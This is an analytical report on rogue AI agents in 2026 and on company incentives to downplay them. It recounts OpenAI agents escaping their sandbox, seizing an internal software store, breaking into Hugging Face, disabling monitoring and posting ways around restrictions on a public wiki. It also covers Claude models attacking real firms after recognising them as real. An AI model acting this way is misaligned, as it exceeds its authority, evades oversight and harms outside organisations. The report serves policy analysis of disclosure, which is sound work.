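# Incentives to Downplay Signs of a Rogue AI Model, and Whether Disclosure Laws Counter Them

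## What is a sign of a rogue model, and who sees it first?

A rogue model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts against or beyond its instructions, outside the control of its developer, the company that trains or runs it. It may do so inside the developer's network or on the internet. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organisation, still described the danger in *AI Loss of Control Risk* as hypothetical, with no hard evidence behind it. By August, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the institute was placing three real incidents at level 2 of 5 on its warning scale, the level for isolated incidents outside the laboratory.

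A company will probably have the first evidence of a rogue model, and may have reasons to say little about it. Several governments now require companies to report serious AI incidents, or the computer break-ins that might reveal one. How much these requirements can achieve depends first on what the evidence looks like and who holds it.

Most of the concern is about AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can work through a long task without a person approving each step. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the internet and the company's other machines. An agent that gets out of its sandbox usually still runs on the developer's hardware, so the developer can stop it by ending the run. It is much worse if the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, get out. Anyone with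 a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model, and the developer can't shut down a copy on someone else's machine.

Experts disagree about what counts as losing control of AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". A 2025 US Senate bill is much broader, and its list of scenarios begins with a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected such definitions and proposed three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent,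 as in human extinction.

A loss-of-control incident here means any event in which people fail, even temporarily, to direct or stop an AI system that they should control. This broad definition suits early warning because evidence that arrives once control is extremely hard to regain is too late. An early sign is evidence that a model may be rogue, available to someone before anyone is sure and before large harm occurs. The first incidents are likely to be small. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It expected agents to be able to make them substantially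 more robust within months.

### The signs and their dull explanations

The developer has the most detailed evidence. It can log every command an agent runs, often alongside the model's written reasoning, and it has security alerts and records of who is using which chips. The Institute for Security and Technology lists seven behaviours to watch for, including deception, resistance to shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. An engineer on duty sees more ordinary signs, such as alerts and outages. According to its own technical report, OpenAI received an alert in June 2026 about a port sweep, a scan of many machines for open connections, inside its research network. A week later, agent traffic overloaded an internal store of software packages and it stopped working. Agents exceeding their bounds caused both incidents. But a test of hacking skill should also produce port sweeps,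 software stores fail for many reasons, and unexplained chip use usually comes from a forgotten experiment.

A victim firm is a company whose systems or services a model has entered or misused without permission. It sees an intrusion but doesn't know who or what is behind it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company could tell that an automated agent system was at work, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that it did not know which model drove the attack. Few victims would have learned even that much, since Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI in its defense. The ordinary explanation for such an attack is a criminal using an AI agent, and a rogue agent differs from a criminal's agent in its instructions, which the victim cannot see.

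Many victims of computer break-ins learn of the intruder from someone else. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that in its investigations of 2025 break-ins, the victim discovered the intrusion first in 52% of cases. Outsiders told the victim in 34%, and the attackers themselves did in 14%. The median intrusion lasted 14 days before discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Google Cloud's report on the same data, gives a median of 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans hired as remote IT workers under false identities. A rogue model that took computing power or information without demanding a ransom would have as little reason as a spy to reveal itself, so the 122-day figure may be the better guide.

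Cloud and payment companies would see a rogue model as an unusual customer. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 traces that an uncontrolled AI system might leave, though they had no confirmed case to check the list against. They rate unexpected connections, or copies spreading across servers, as strong evidence, but these traces are hard for an outsider to observe and become easy only with a regulator's access to company data. They have the most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models, because an agent that depends on a rented model has to send each step of its reasoning there. They add that these providers are not the organisations now looking for AI safety risks. A customer who works around the clock, opens accounts in several regions and keeps changing payment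 cards may instead be a reseller, a heavily automated start-up or a thief mining cryptocurrency. Bollinger and colleagues rate activity at an inhuman pace as weak evidence because it is easy to mimic.

Security teams work mostly with ambiguous evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for a security team, reproduces a real ticket from July 2026. A machine inside an organisation had contacted an address belonging to a tunnelling service, which lets people reach internal systems from outside. The service has many lawful users, but at least one known hacking group also uses it. The ticket is labelled "warning", lists the cause as unconfirmed and includes a question about whether the traffic was expected. An early sign of a rogue model could easily arrive as a similar ticket, in a queue with hundreds of others.

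There is also no agreed test for telling a loss of control from an isolated failure. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for an emergency response. More than a year later, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) still listed as an open problem which combinations of signs indicate that a system is slipping out of control and which indicate an isolated failure in a test. A company that hesitates over an odd log entry may therefore be honestly unsure, but it also has room to choose the interpretation that suits it.

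### Noticing, recognising and telling

A warning reaches people outside the company only if someone inside notices the evidence, recognises what it may mean, and tells them. If any of these steps fails, outsiders hear nothing.

In late July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its past test runs and found three incidents in which its model Claude had entered the systems of outside organisations. The earliest was in April. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, nobody had been monitoring those runs in real time.

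OpenAI's port-sweep alert passed that step but not the next. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were leaving one another messages in the software store, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI writes that the people in charge of incident response did not see the significance of the messages at the time. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI approached Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had carried out the intrusion.

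Only the last step is about candour, and a company can fail at it in several ways. Suppose a developer finds a large, unexplained transfer of data out of its network. If it tells no one, that is concealment. If it reports "a configuration error with no impact" when nobody has checked where the data went, that is downplaying, which means describing an incident as smaller, more ordinary or better understood than the evidence supports. It may also choose not to look, by letting the logs expire on their usual thirty-day schedule or by closing the inquiry once it finds a harmless explanation. Downplaying can be hard to tell from honest error because the evidence often allows a harmless explanation, so an investigator has to ask what the company knew when it wrote the statement. A company that chose not to look can answer that it knew nothing.

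Whom the company tells also matters. A confidential report to a regulator, a cybersecurity agency or the police lets one office compare events at many firms, and it spares the company public alarm. But it doesn't alert other victims, who may not know to search their systems for the intruder. A public statement reaches them, along with customers, investors and people who want to copy the attack. Hugging Face made both a confidential report and a public statement. A company may also privately tell a software supplier about a flaw that the company's agents exploited, as OpenAI did in early July. The company does not have to mention in that notice that an AI agent found the flaw.

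### Why days matter

Delay does more harm when a rogue model can copy itself, because someone has to find and disable every working copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test in which a freely downloadable model copied itself onto three further machines, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers had instructed it to do so and had left the machines easy to enter, so the test shows that the model was able to replicate, not that it was inclined to.

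Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, worked out when a population of such agents would grow. Their equation is

τ · dN/dt = N · [κ · p(N) − μ]

where N is the number of agents and τ the average length of one joint attempt to add more. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and success adds κ new agents for each existing one. Over the same period the population loses a share μ to detection, shutdown or exhausted budgets. It grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. Say that a success doubles the population (κ = 1) and that defenders remove a fifth of it each round (μ = 0.2): the agents then gain ground only if more than one attempt in five succeeds. If larger groups succeed more often, there is a critical size below which the population dwindles and above which it takes off, although no single agent has become any more capable. An early warning can reach defenders while the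 number is still below that size. It can also raise μ, because people start looking, and so push the critical size up. Crawley and Tanaka offer this as a toy model, without real-world estimates, and it holds μ constant although a bigger population might be easier to spot. If that effect were strong, delay would matter less than the equation implies.

### Three test cases

Three hypothetical cases cover the main possibilities, and readers can test a reporting law against them. In each case, the developer is a Californian company with $2 billion in yearly revenue, shares traded in New York, and customers across the United States and Europe.

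In Case A, agents escape control inside the developer's network. During a training run, they find an administrator's password and use it to start forty more agents on idle chips. These run for eleven days, until an engineer on weekend duty notices that a cluster with no scheduled work is busy. The company then ends the runs. It has lost about $60,000 of computing time, but no data has left the network and no customer has been affected. All the evidence is in the developer's own logs, so no outsider could reconstruct what happened.

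In Case B, agents taking a hacking test reach the internet and break into one outside company. The company has 900 employees, is publicly traded in New York, and hosts appointment booking for clinics in Ohio and the Netherlands. The agents copy some internal passwords and read a test database that holds no patient records. The booking pages run slowly for forty minutes, and the clean-up costs $300,000. On the third day, the company's security team notices a very fast intruder that it can't identify. The developer has a record of the agents' outgoing connections, but nobody has read it. Either company could work out what happened if it had the other's logs, but neither knows to ask for them.

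In Case C, a copy of the model runs on rented servers. Three weeks earlier, the developer's monitoring flagged a large outgoing transfer of the model's weights, but staff took it for a backup. The copy now rents machines from five cloud companies in three countries, using stolen card details, and takes about $300 each from some 2,000 small online shops through false refund claims, or about $600,000 in all. Each shop sees routine fraud, the cloud companies see a customer whose activity is unusual, and a payment company sees a cluster of disputed charges. None of them has any evidence that an AI model is responsible, and the developer, which could recognise its own model, does not know the copy exists. Connecting the events would take an office that receives reports from the cloud companies, the payment company and the developer, and compares them.

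## What did companies disclose about escaped agents in 2026, and when?

In 2026, real agents at OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly what the agents in Cases A and B do. Enough dates are public to work out how long each warning took to be passed on and, in most cases, where it was held up. The break-in at Hugging Face has the fullest record, most of it from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. OpenAI decided what went into that report, although outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate the key findings. The report's most reliable parts are probably the several admissions that reflect badly on the company.

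### Fifty-six days at OpenAI

The agents escaped by exploiting flaws in the internal software store, which had the internet access they lacked. OpenAI made its first public statement eight weeks after its staff first saw this kind of behavior.

| Date | Event | Days since May 26 |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 (approx.) | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | 0 |
| June 27 | An alert sounds; on-call staff let the run continue | 32 |
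| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken control of the software store | 40 |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests | 42 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | 46–48 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 51 |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | 52 |
| July 19 | A new alert sounds; OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 54 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | 55 |
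| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | 56 |

The first gap is the longest. OpenAI does not say which team saw the agents in late May or what that team decided to do. On June 27, on-call staff became the second group inside the company to see the agents' message board, which was part of their explanation for the port-sweep alert. Yet the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know the board existed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report.

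The lost weeks probably made the agents harder to contain. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from OpenAI's early August talk at Black Hat, a security conference. In this timeline, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model on June 11, sixteen days after the first sighting, and that model could read the notes earlier agents had left. The technical report confirms that the model behind most of the attack learned while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. During one of its training runs, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Closing the board in May would have given the model less practice at using one.

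On June 27, staff correctly identified the cause of the alert but were reassured by it. OpenAI now expects staff on duty to pause the activity, rather than let it continue, if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. The June alert was genuine, so the new rule would have stopped the run if the monitoring system had ranked the alert among the most serious.

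The misjudgement of July 5 is harder to excuse because the evidence was much stronger. After the software store failed late on July 4, responders found an unauthorised user account and added programs that could run commands, which together meant someone had administrator control. They took the store offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, repaired the flaw they knew about and told the supplier the next day. The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, two days after the discovery, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8. The responders had taken the incident for a software fault and fixed that, but the larger problem was that the agents kept looking for ways out.

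OpenAI seems not to have known what its agents were doing between July 8 and July 19. The agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on July 11, and within two days they had done so on 41 servers. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on July 20, nine days after the first command and seven days after the intrusion ended. The evidence had been in its own logs. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate after the event, knowing what to look for, so it may overstate how early the warning would have come. But several agents wrote openly that they were attacking an outside company, so a monitor would not have needed to be very sophisticated to catch them.

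Hugging Face disclosed more quickly, publishing its statement on Thursday, July 16, five days after the first command ran on its servers. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company detected them in the following days. The improvements it announced included an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. Hugging Face named two possible sources for the agents, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and a freely downloadable model without safeguards. Both explanations imply a human attacker, and the company did not list a developer's own test gone wrong as a possibility.

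### When the two companies first spoke

Accounts differ by a day on when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. Willison lists the contact under July 16, the date of Hugging Face's disclosure, while OpenAI's technical report gives July 17. The later date is better supported because the report explicitly says OpenAI made contact the day after the disclosure, whereas Willison was working from a video of a talk and covered both the disclosure and OpenAI's inquiry in one entry. Both accounts place the contact after Hugging Face had gone public.

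The companies made the connection in a second conversation, on July 20. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's software store. Each company had held part of the evidence, much as in Case B.

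OpenAI probably did not yet suspect its own agents on July 17, so its call to Hugging Face as a customer was probably not an attempt to learn how much Hugging Face knew. If OpenAI had suspected its agents of breaking into a business partner, it would hardly have left them running on its own systems for two more days. On July 19 an alert sounded at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents took full control of a machine in OpenAI's research network and created an administrator account for themselves.

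Still, someone at OpenAI might have asked sooner whether its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had described a swarm of AI agents, apparently built on tools for security research. Eleven days before that description appeared, OpenAI had found its own agents in control of an internal server. OpenAI therefore seems not to have known from July 16 to July 20 that its agents were responsible, partly because it did not consider the possibility.

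### What OpenAI told the public, and in what order

OpenAI disclosed quickly, telling Hugging Face the same day it found out and the public the next day. Its July 21 statement did not play down the break-in. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and identified its own models as the cause.

OpenAI's statement did not mention the sighting in May, the June alert or the takeover of the software store on July 5. It said the company's tests ran in a "highly isolated environment", although sixteen days earlier OpenAI's responders had found agents in control of the service that was supposed to keep them isolated. That description comes close to downplaying in the strict sense, because the company held evidence against it. The statement also described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and then said that OpenAI's security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally".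 The technical report shows that this discovery, the July 19 alert, concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face had found the intrusion into its own servers, as the statement acknowledged in the next sentence. Even so, a reader in July could easily have concluded that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way.

Some of this could be innocent. The company had begun connecting the two investigations only a day earlier, it labelled its findings preliminary, and the May sighting may not yet have surfaced. But the people responsible for security knew about the July 5 incident, because it had gone through the formal response process.

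The rest came out over the following five weeks. In an update on July 28, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and "a few accounts" during other tests. It said the pre-release model was an internal prototype, correcting the impression that a model intended for release had taken part. It also wrote that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. That statement could be accurate even if there were many lesser incidents.

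By then, the press had reported details that OpenAI had not disclosed. On August 4, State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI, quoting published accounts of earlier "red flags". According to one, an agent had left notes in OpenAI's infrastructure explaining how agents could free themselves from its constraints. According to another, someone or something had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. The next day, in the Black Hat talk, OpenAI described the message board and the first unauthorised internet access, which had happened 71 days earlier. Willison's timeline of the talk does not include the team's sighting in May or the June 27 alert. OpenAI acknowledged both on August 26, 92 days after the sighting and 36 days after its first statement. It also conceded that, with the benefit of hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could ...".

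Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, argued that the August reports showed a far larger incident than OpenAI's first disclosures had suggested. Casar (2026) cited the roughly 1,200 agents that had coordinated on the message board and the 700 or so that had joined the attack. Those figures are weak evidence of downplaying because they came from an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which drew on agents' transcripts that OpenAI could not have worked through in a day. Casar had stronger grounds for complaining that no OpenAI document had described, confirmed or denied the reports of disconnected monitoring. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that the technical report also left out the instructions OpenAI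 had given the agents.

### The German wiki

The second incident began in the same week of May and involved different agents. On May 24, AI agents working on timed research tasks started posting on DseWiki, a German-language site for software developers that anyone can edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Unlike the agents in the hacking tests, these agents had permission to use the web, but it is very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to share answers on a stranger's website. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents left roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. The posts included ways around OpenAI's restrictions and a way to tell when a session was about to end.

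The wiki's moderator was the first to act, and began deleting pages in June. The agents responded by making backup copies. On June 21, visitors using IP addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the site as a person would. The agents' edits stopped the next day, and nothing more happened in public for over two months.

In late August two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the posts while searching the internet for traces of unauthorised agents. Their group, the Nightingale Collective, published a report on September 4. Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters brought the story to a wide audience the same day with *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company could not respond properly to a report it had not been allowed to see. OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5, 104 days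 after the first post and 76 days after the visits from its network.

Accounts conflict over what happened inside OpenAI during those 76 days. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki "weeks ago" and kept quiet about it while executives dealt with the Hugging Face affair. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more closely at a pattern of such behaviour, but others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI's spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false."

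The denial is narrower than the allegation. It concerns the legal team and "the incident", while the four people were talking about an inquiry into the broader pattern and named lawyers as only some of those who resisted. It also does not address the claim about what officials knew. Satter later asked OpenAI what it had known and why it had waited until the story appeared, but received no immediate reply. Some retellings overstate the accusation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that executives pressured employees to keep quiet, but the original Reuters story contains no such claim.

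The server logs are the best evidence that does not depend on anonymous sources. They suggest that someone at OpenAI was reading the wiki by June 21, and the sudden end of the editing suggests that this person, or a colleague, could switch the agents off. The logs don't show how senior the visitor was. An engineer may well have found a training run misbehaving, ended it, and considered the problem a bug. The run may also have happened to finish that day.

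OpenAI's explanation fits the first of those possibilities. Its September 5 statement said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended, "largely as a research question", and so described it in research publications and the documents that accompany new models. The Hugging Face break-in harmed the security of two companies, so OpenAI handled it through the formal incident process. The wiki seemed to OpenAI like another example of a kind of behaviour it had already documented. On this account, OpenAI was silent in June and July because it misclassified the wiki, which need not have involved a decision to hide anything.

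That explanation is harder to accept for the second half of August. "Weeks" before Reuters published the wiki story on September 4 means August 21 at the latest, so if the two people are right, officials knew about the wiki when OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. A spokesperson said that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in that report, which is reasonable. But on August 31, OpenAI also answered a letter from members of Congress that asked about other cases. Casar wanted to know how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without authorisation, and how often models in internal use had acted outside their authorised boundaries. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them.

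The members of Congress plainly wanted to hear about incidents like the wiki, though a careful lawyer could argue that neither question strictly covered it. The agents there had permission to be on the web, and a model in training is arguably not in internal use. If officials knew, the footnote was a choice not to tell Congress, and the clearest example of such a choice in the 2026 record. Whether they knew is still in doubt, because the claim rests on two unnamed people and on OpenAI's failure to contradict them. OpenAI did report the wiki to the European Commission, which confirmed the filing on September 7 but would not give its date, so the company may have told a regulator while saying nothing to the public.

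OpenAI wrote on September 5 that its disclosure practices "need to expand for this new phase of model capabilities". The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" for standards on sharing such events. OpenAI was also still notifying others its models had affected in less significant ways. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes outside volunteers finding further sites within days of the first report.

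By September 9, researchers had identified at least twelve more websites that OpenAI's agents had reached (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. They had exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. They had also used access keys that their owners had left exposed online to collect public crime figures from an FBI site. The harm was slight in each case. But the edits to the chemistry wiki ran from May to July, so if someone at OpenAI did stop the agents on DseWiki in June, the behaviour continued elsewhere. A search of the open web could have revealed this at any time, since volunteers without access to OpenAI's logs found it in a few days.

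Senator Richard Blumenthal's office drew a different conclusion from the same events, asking OpenAI how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). Failure to notice is the most likely explanation for the first 28 days on DseWiki, up to the visits of June 21, but probably not for the period after that.

### Anthropic's disclosures

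Anthropic's incidents differed in that nobody knew about them for a very long time, but the company acted quickly once it found out. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had left Claude connected to the real internet, so it did not have to break out. Claude then attacked real organisations in place of the simulated ones.

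IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued even after recognising that the system was real. A second model published a malicious software package that 15 real computers downloaded within an hour. A third stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

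The earliest of these events took place in April, 85 to 114 days before Anthropic discovered it on July 24. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own logs. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests that day, when staff found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It identified all three incidents the next day. On July 27, it notified its testing partner, Irregular, and the affected organisations. It told the public on July 30, six days after the discovery.

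Those six days do not look like concealment. Three of them passed before the victims heard anything, which would matter a good deal if an intruder were still active, but much less once the company had stopped the tests. More worryingly, Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, and that Anthropic had still not managed to reach the third at the time of the announcement. Without Anthropic's disclosure, two of these break-ins would very probably have stayed unknown, and the third might have as well.

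Anthropic then searched much more widely, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that it found four cases, all in tests that the same partner had built. Anthropic's August 31 follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), also discussed a case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had made public on August 4. The institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access for a hacking test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Because the institute had run the test, it had the evidence and could announce the incident itself.

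### Who spoke first

| Incident | First public account | Developer's own account | Main delay and its likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Victim, July 16 | July 21 | 9 days from first command to recognition: ignorance |
| Earlier signs inside OpenAI | Press, by August 4 | August 5 and 26 | 40 days from first sighting to the first repair: misjudgement |
| German wiki | Outside researchers and press, September 4 | September 5 | 76 days from the visits to confirmation: misclassification at first, then probably a choice |
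| Claude's break-ins during tests | Developer, July 30 | July 30 | 85 to 114 days from the earliest event to discovery: ignorance |

OpenAI was not the first to disclose any of its incidents. This had limited importance in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's own alert and the credentials it found would have led it to Hugging Face on July 20 even if Hugging Face had published nothing. But by then the break-in was public, outside forensic specialists were investigating, and law enforcement had been informed. OpenAI could only choose between announcing its part in the attack and waiting for someone else to discover it. In the wiki incident, nobody was asking at first who was responsible, and OpenAI said nothing until someone asked.

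Anthropic's July 30 announcement is the best evidence that a developer will sometimes volunteer bad news. Two victims had noticed nothing, and no journalist appears to have been close to the story. The timing made disclosure easier, since OpenAI had disclosed something worse nine days earlier. One company's disclosure can also help others find their own incidents. Within three days of OpenAI's statement, Anthropic had found break-ins that had been in its logs since the spring. If OpenAI had published its late-May observations at the time, Anthropic might have searched nearly two months sooner.

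Most of the delays in the table come from ignorance or misjudgement, but the table can't show that deliberate silence is the smaller problem, because it omits any incident that a developer noticed, understood and successfully kept secret. Companies that miss an incident tend to discover it eventually, when an alert sounds or somebody reads the logs, and can then announce it without much embarrassment about the delay, whereas a company that decides to say nothing may never disclose it. The wiki is in the table only because two researchers went looking and the agents had used a site that kept its edit history.

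The total number of incidents, including unannounced ones, has not been disclosed. In August, Rep. Greg Casar asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times in the past year their internal models had acted outside their authorised limits, and whether the companies had told anyone. Neither company gave a number, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

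## Why would an AI developer play an incident down?

Nobody has published an internal document in which an AI developer decides to soften its account of an escaped agent. Outsiders have to infer the motives from how disclosure hurt the companies in 2026, what they left out, and how their staff handled the evidence. The legal motive is the easiest to document because the states that pursued OpenAI put their demands in writing.

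### A public account can become evidence

A regulator can quote a company's public statements about an incident back to it. In August, Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer-protection law and sent OpenAI a demand for documents, the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026). The subpoena defines the "July 2026 Intrusion" largely by reference to OpenAI's blog post as it stood on August 6, and three of its sixteen requests cite the post. For example, OpenAI had mentioned that its models used exposed credentials on other services, and Alabama asked for all material on those cases. The demand covers drafts as well as final versions, so a company that wrote a frank first draft and published a milder one would have to hand over both.

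Saying nothing would have protected OpenAI only in part, because Alabama could still ask about what people had told reporters. Another of its requests quotes a July 24 Reuters story in which unnamed sources described notes that an agent had left for later versions of itself.

California went further and sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He then issued a subpoena, which Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes as part of a broader inquiry into the dangers of OpenAI's models. A year before the investigation, Bonta had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring under an agreement that bound the company to security commitments.

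California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI violated the state's unfair competition law by misleading its customers and the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a whole community, because it threatens any computer connected to the internet.

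Some of the most damaging material in California's lawsuit against OpenAI came from the company itself. According to the state, OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Bonta also relies on two OpenAI publications. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

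But Bonta also uses OpenAI's silence against it. He alleges that the company "thwarted" his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI replies that it has cooperated constructively. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reproduces the company's statement, which lists its technical report, the independent report it commissioned and its notices to affected organisations. OpenAI also complains there that the suit appears to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

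The suit's other demands could hurt a developer much more than its fines. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the fines would total $400,000. They would be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices at issue.

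Victims could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Act punishes anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation, and it lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The booking company in Case B, whose clean-up cost $300,000, would easily pass that threshold. But a developer whose agents broke out against its wishes can argue, whether it is prosecuted or sued, that no person intended the intrusion, and it is unsettled whether an agent's purpose counts as the company's. The Act also excludes suits over negligently designed software.

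To win an ordinary negligence claim, the victim has to show that the developer owed it reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the loss. The victim doesn't have to show intent. Much depends on whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. California already argues along these lines, calling the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and pointing to signs in the preceding weeks that OpenAI "ignored or missed".

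Early signs therefore create a different legal risk from the incident itself. A near miss injures nobody and gives nobody a claim, but if harm follows later, an engineer's note about the near miss becomes proof that the company knew. A developer worried about liability has some reason not to publish the note, write it, or start the inquiry that would produce it. This is an inference from how liability works, with only circumstantial support. OpenAI's first statement described the break-in and omitted the earlier signs. OpenAI names outside counsel as a key partner in its response and says that CrowdStrike and other experts were there to assist counsel. When the technical report came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that it contained almost none of the models' own words and none of the employees' reasoning. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026),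 he noted that the independent report published alongside it did quote the models. A claimant would most want to know the employees' reasoning from May and June, though a company might leave it out simply to spare individual engineers.

### Releases, customers and investors

Treating an incident as serious can mean losing the use of a valuable model, even if no outsider ever hears of the incident. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the Hugging Face attack. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. The company gave up, at least temporarily, a model it describes as highly capable. Anyone who had argued in June that the agents' message board was serious would have been asking the company to make a smaller sacrifice of the same kind, on weaker evidence.

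Safety findings can also stop a product's release. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October and use in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authority and one on reporting what it had done.

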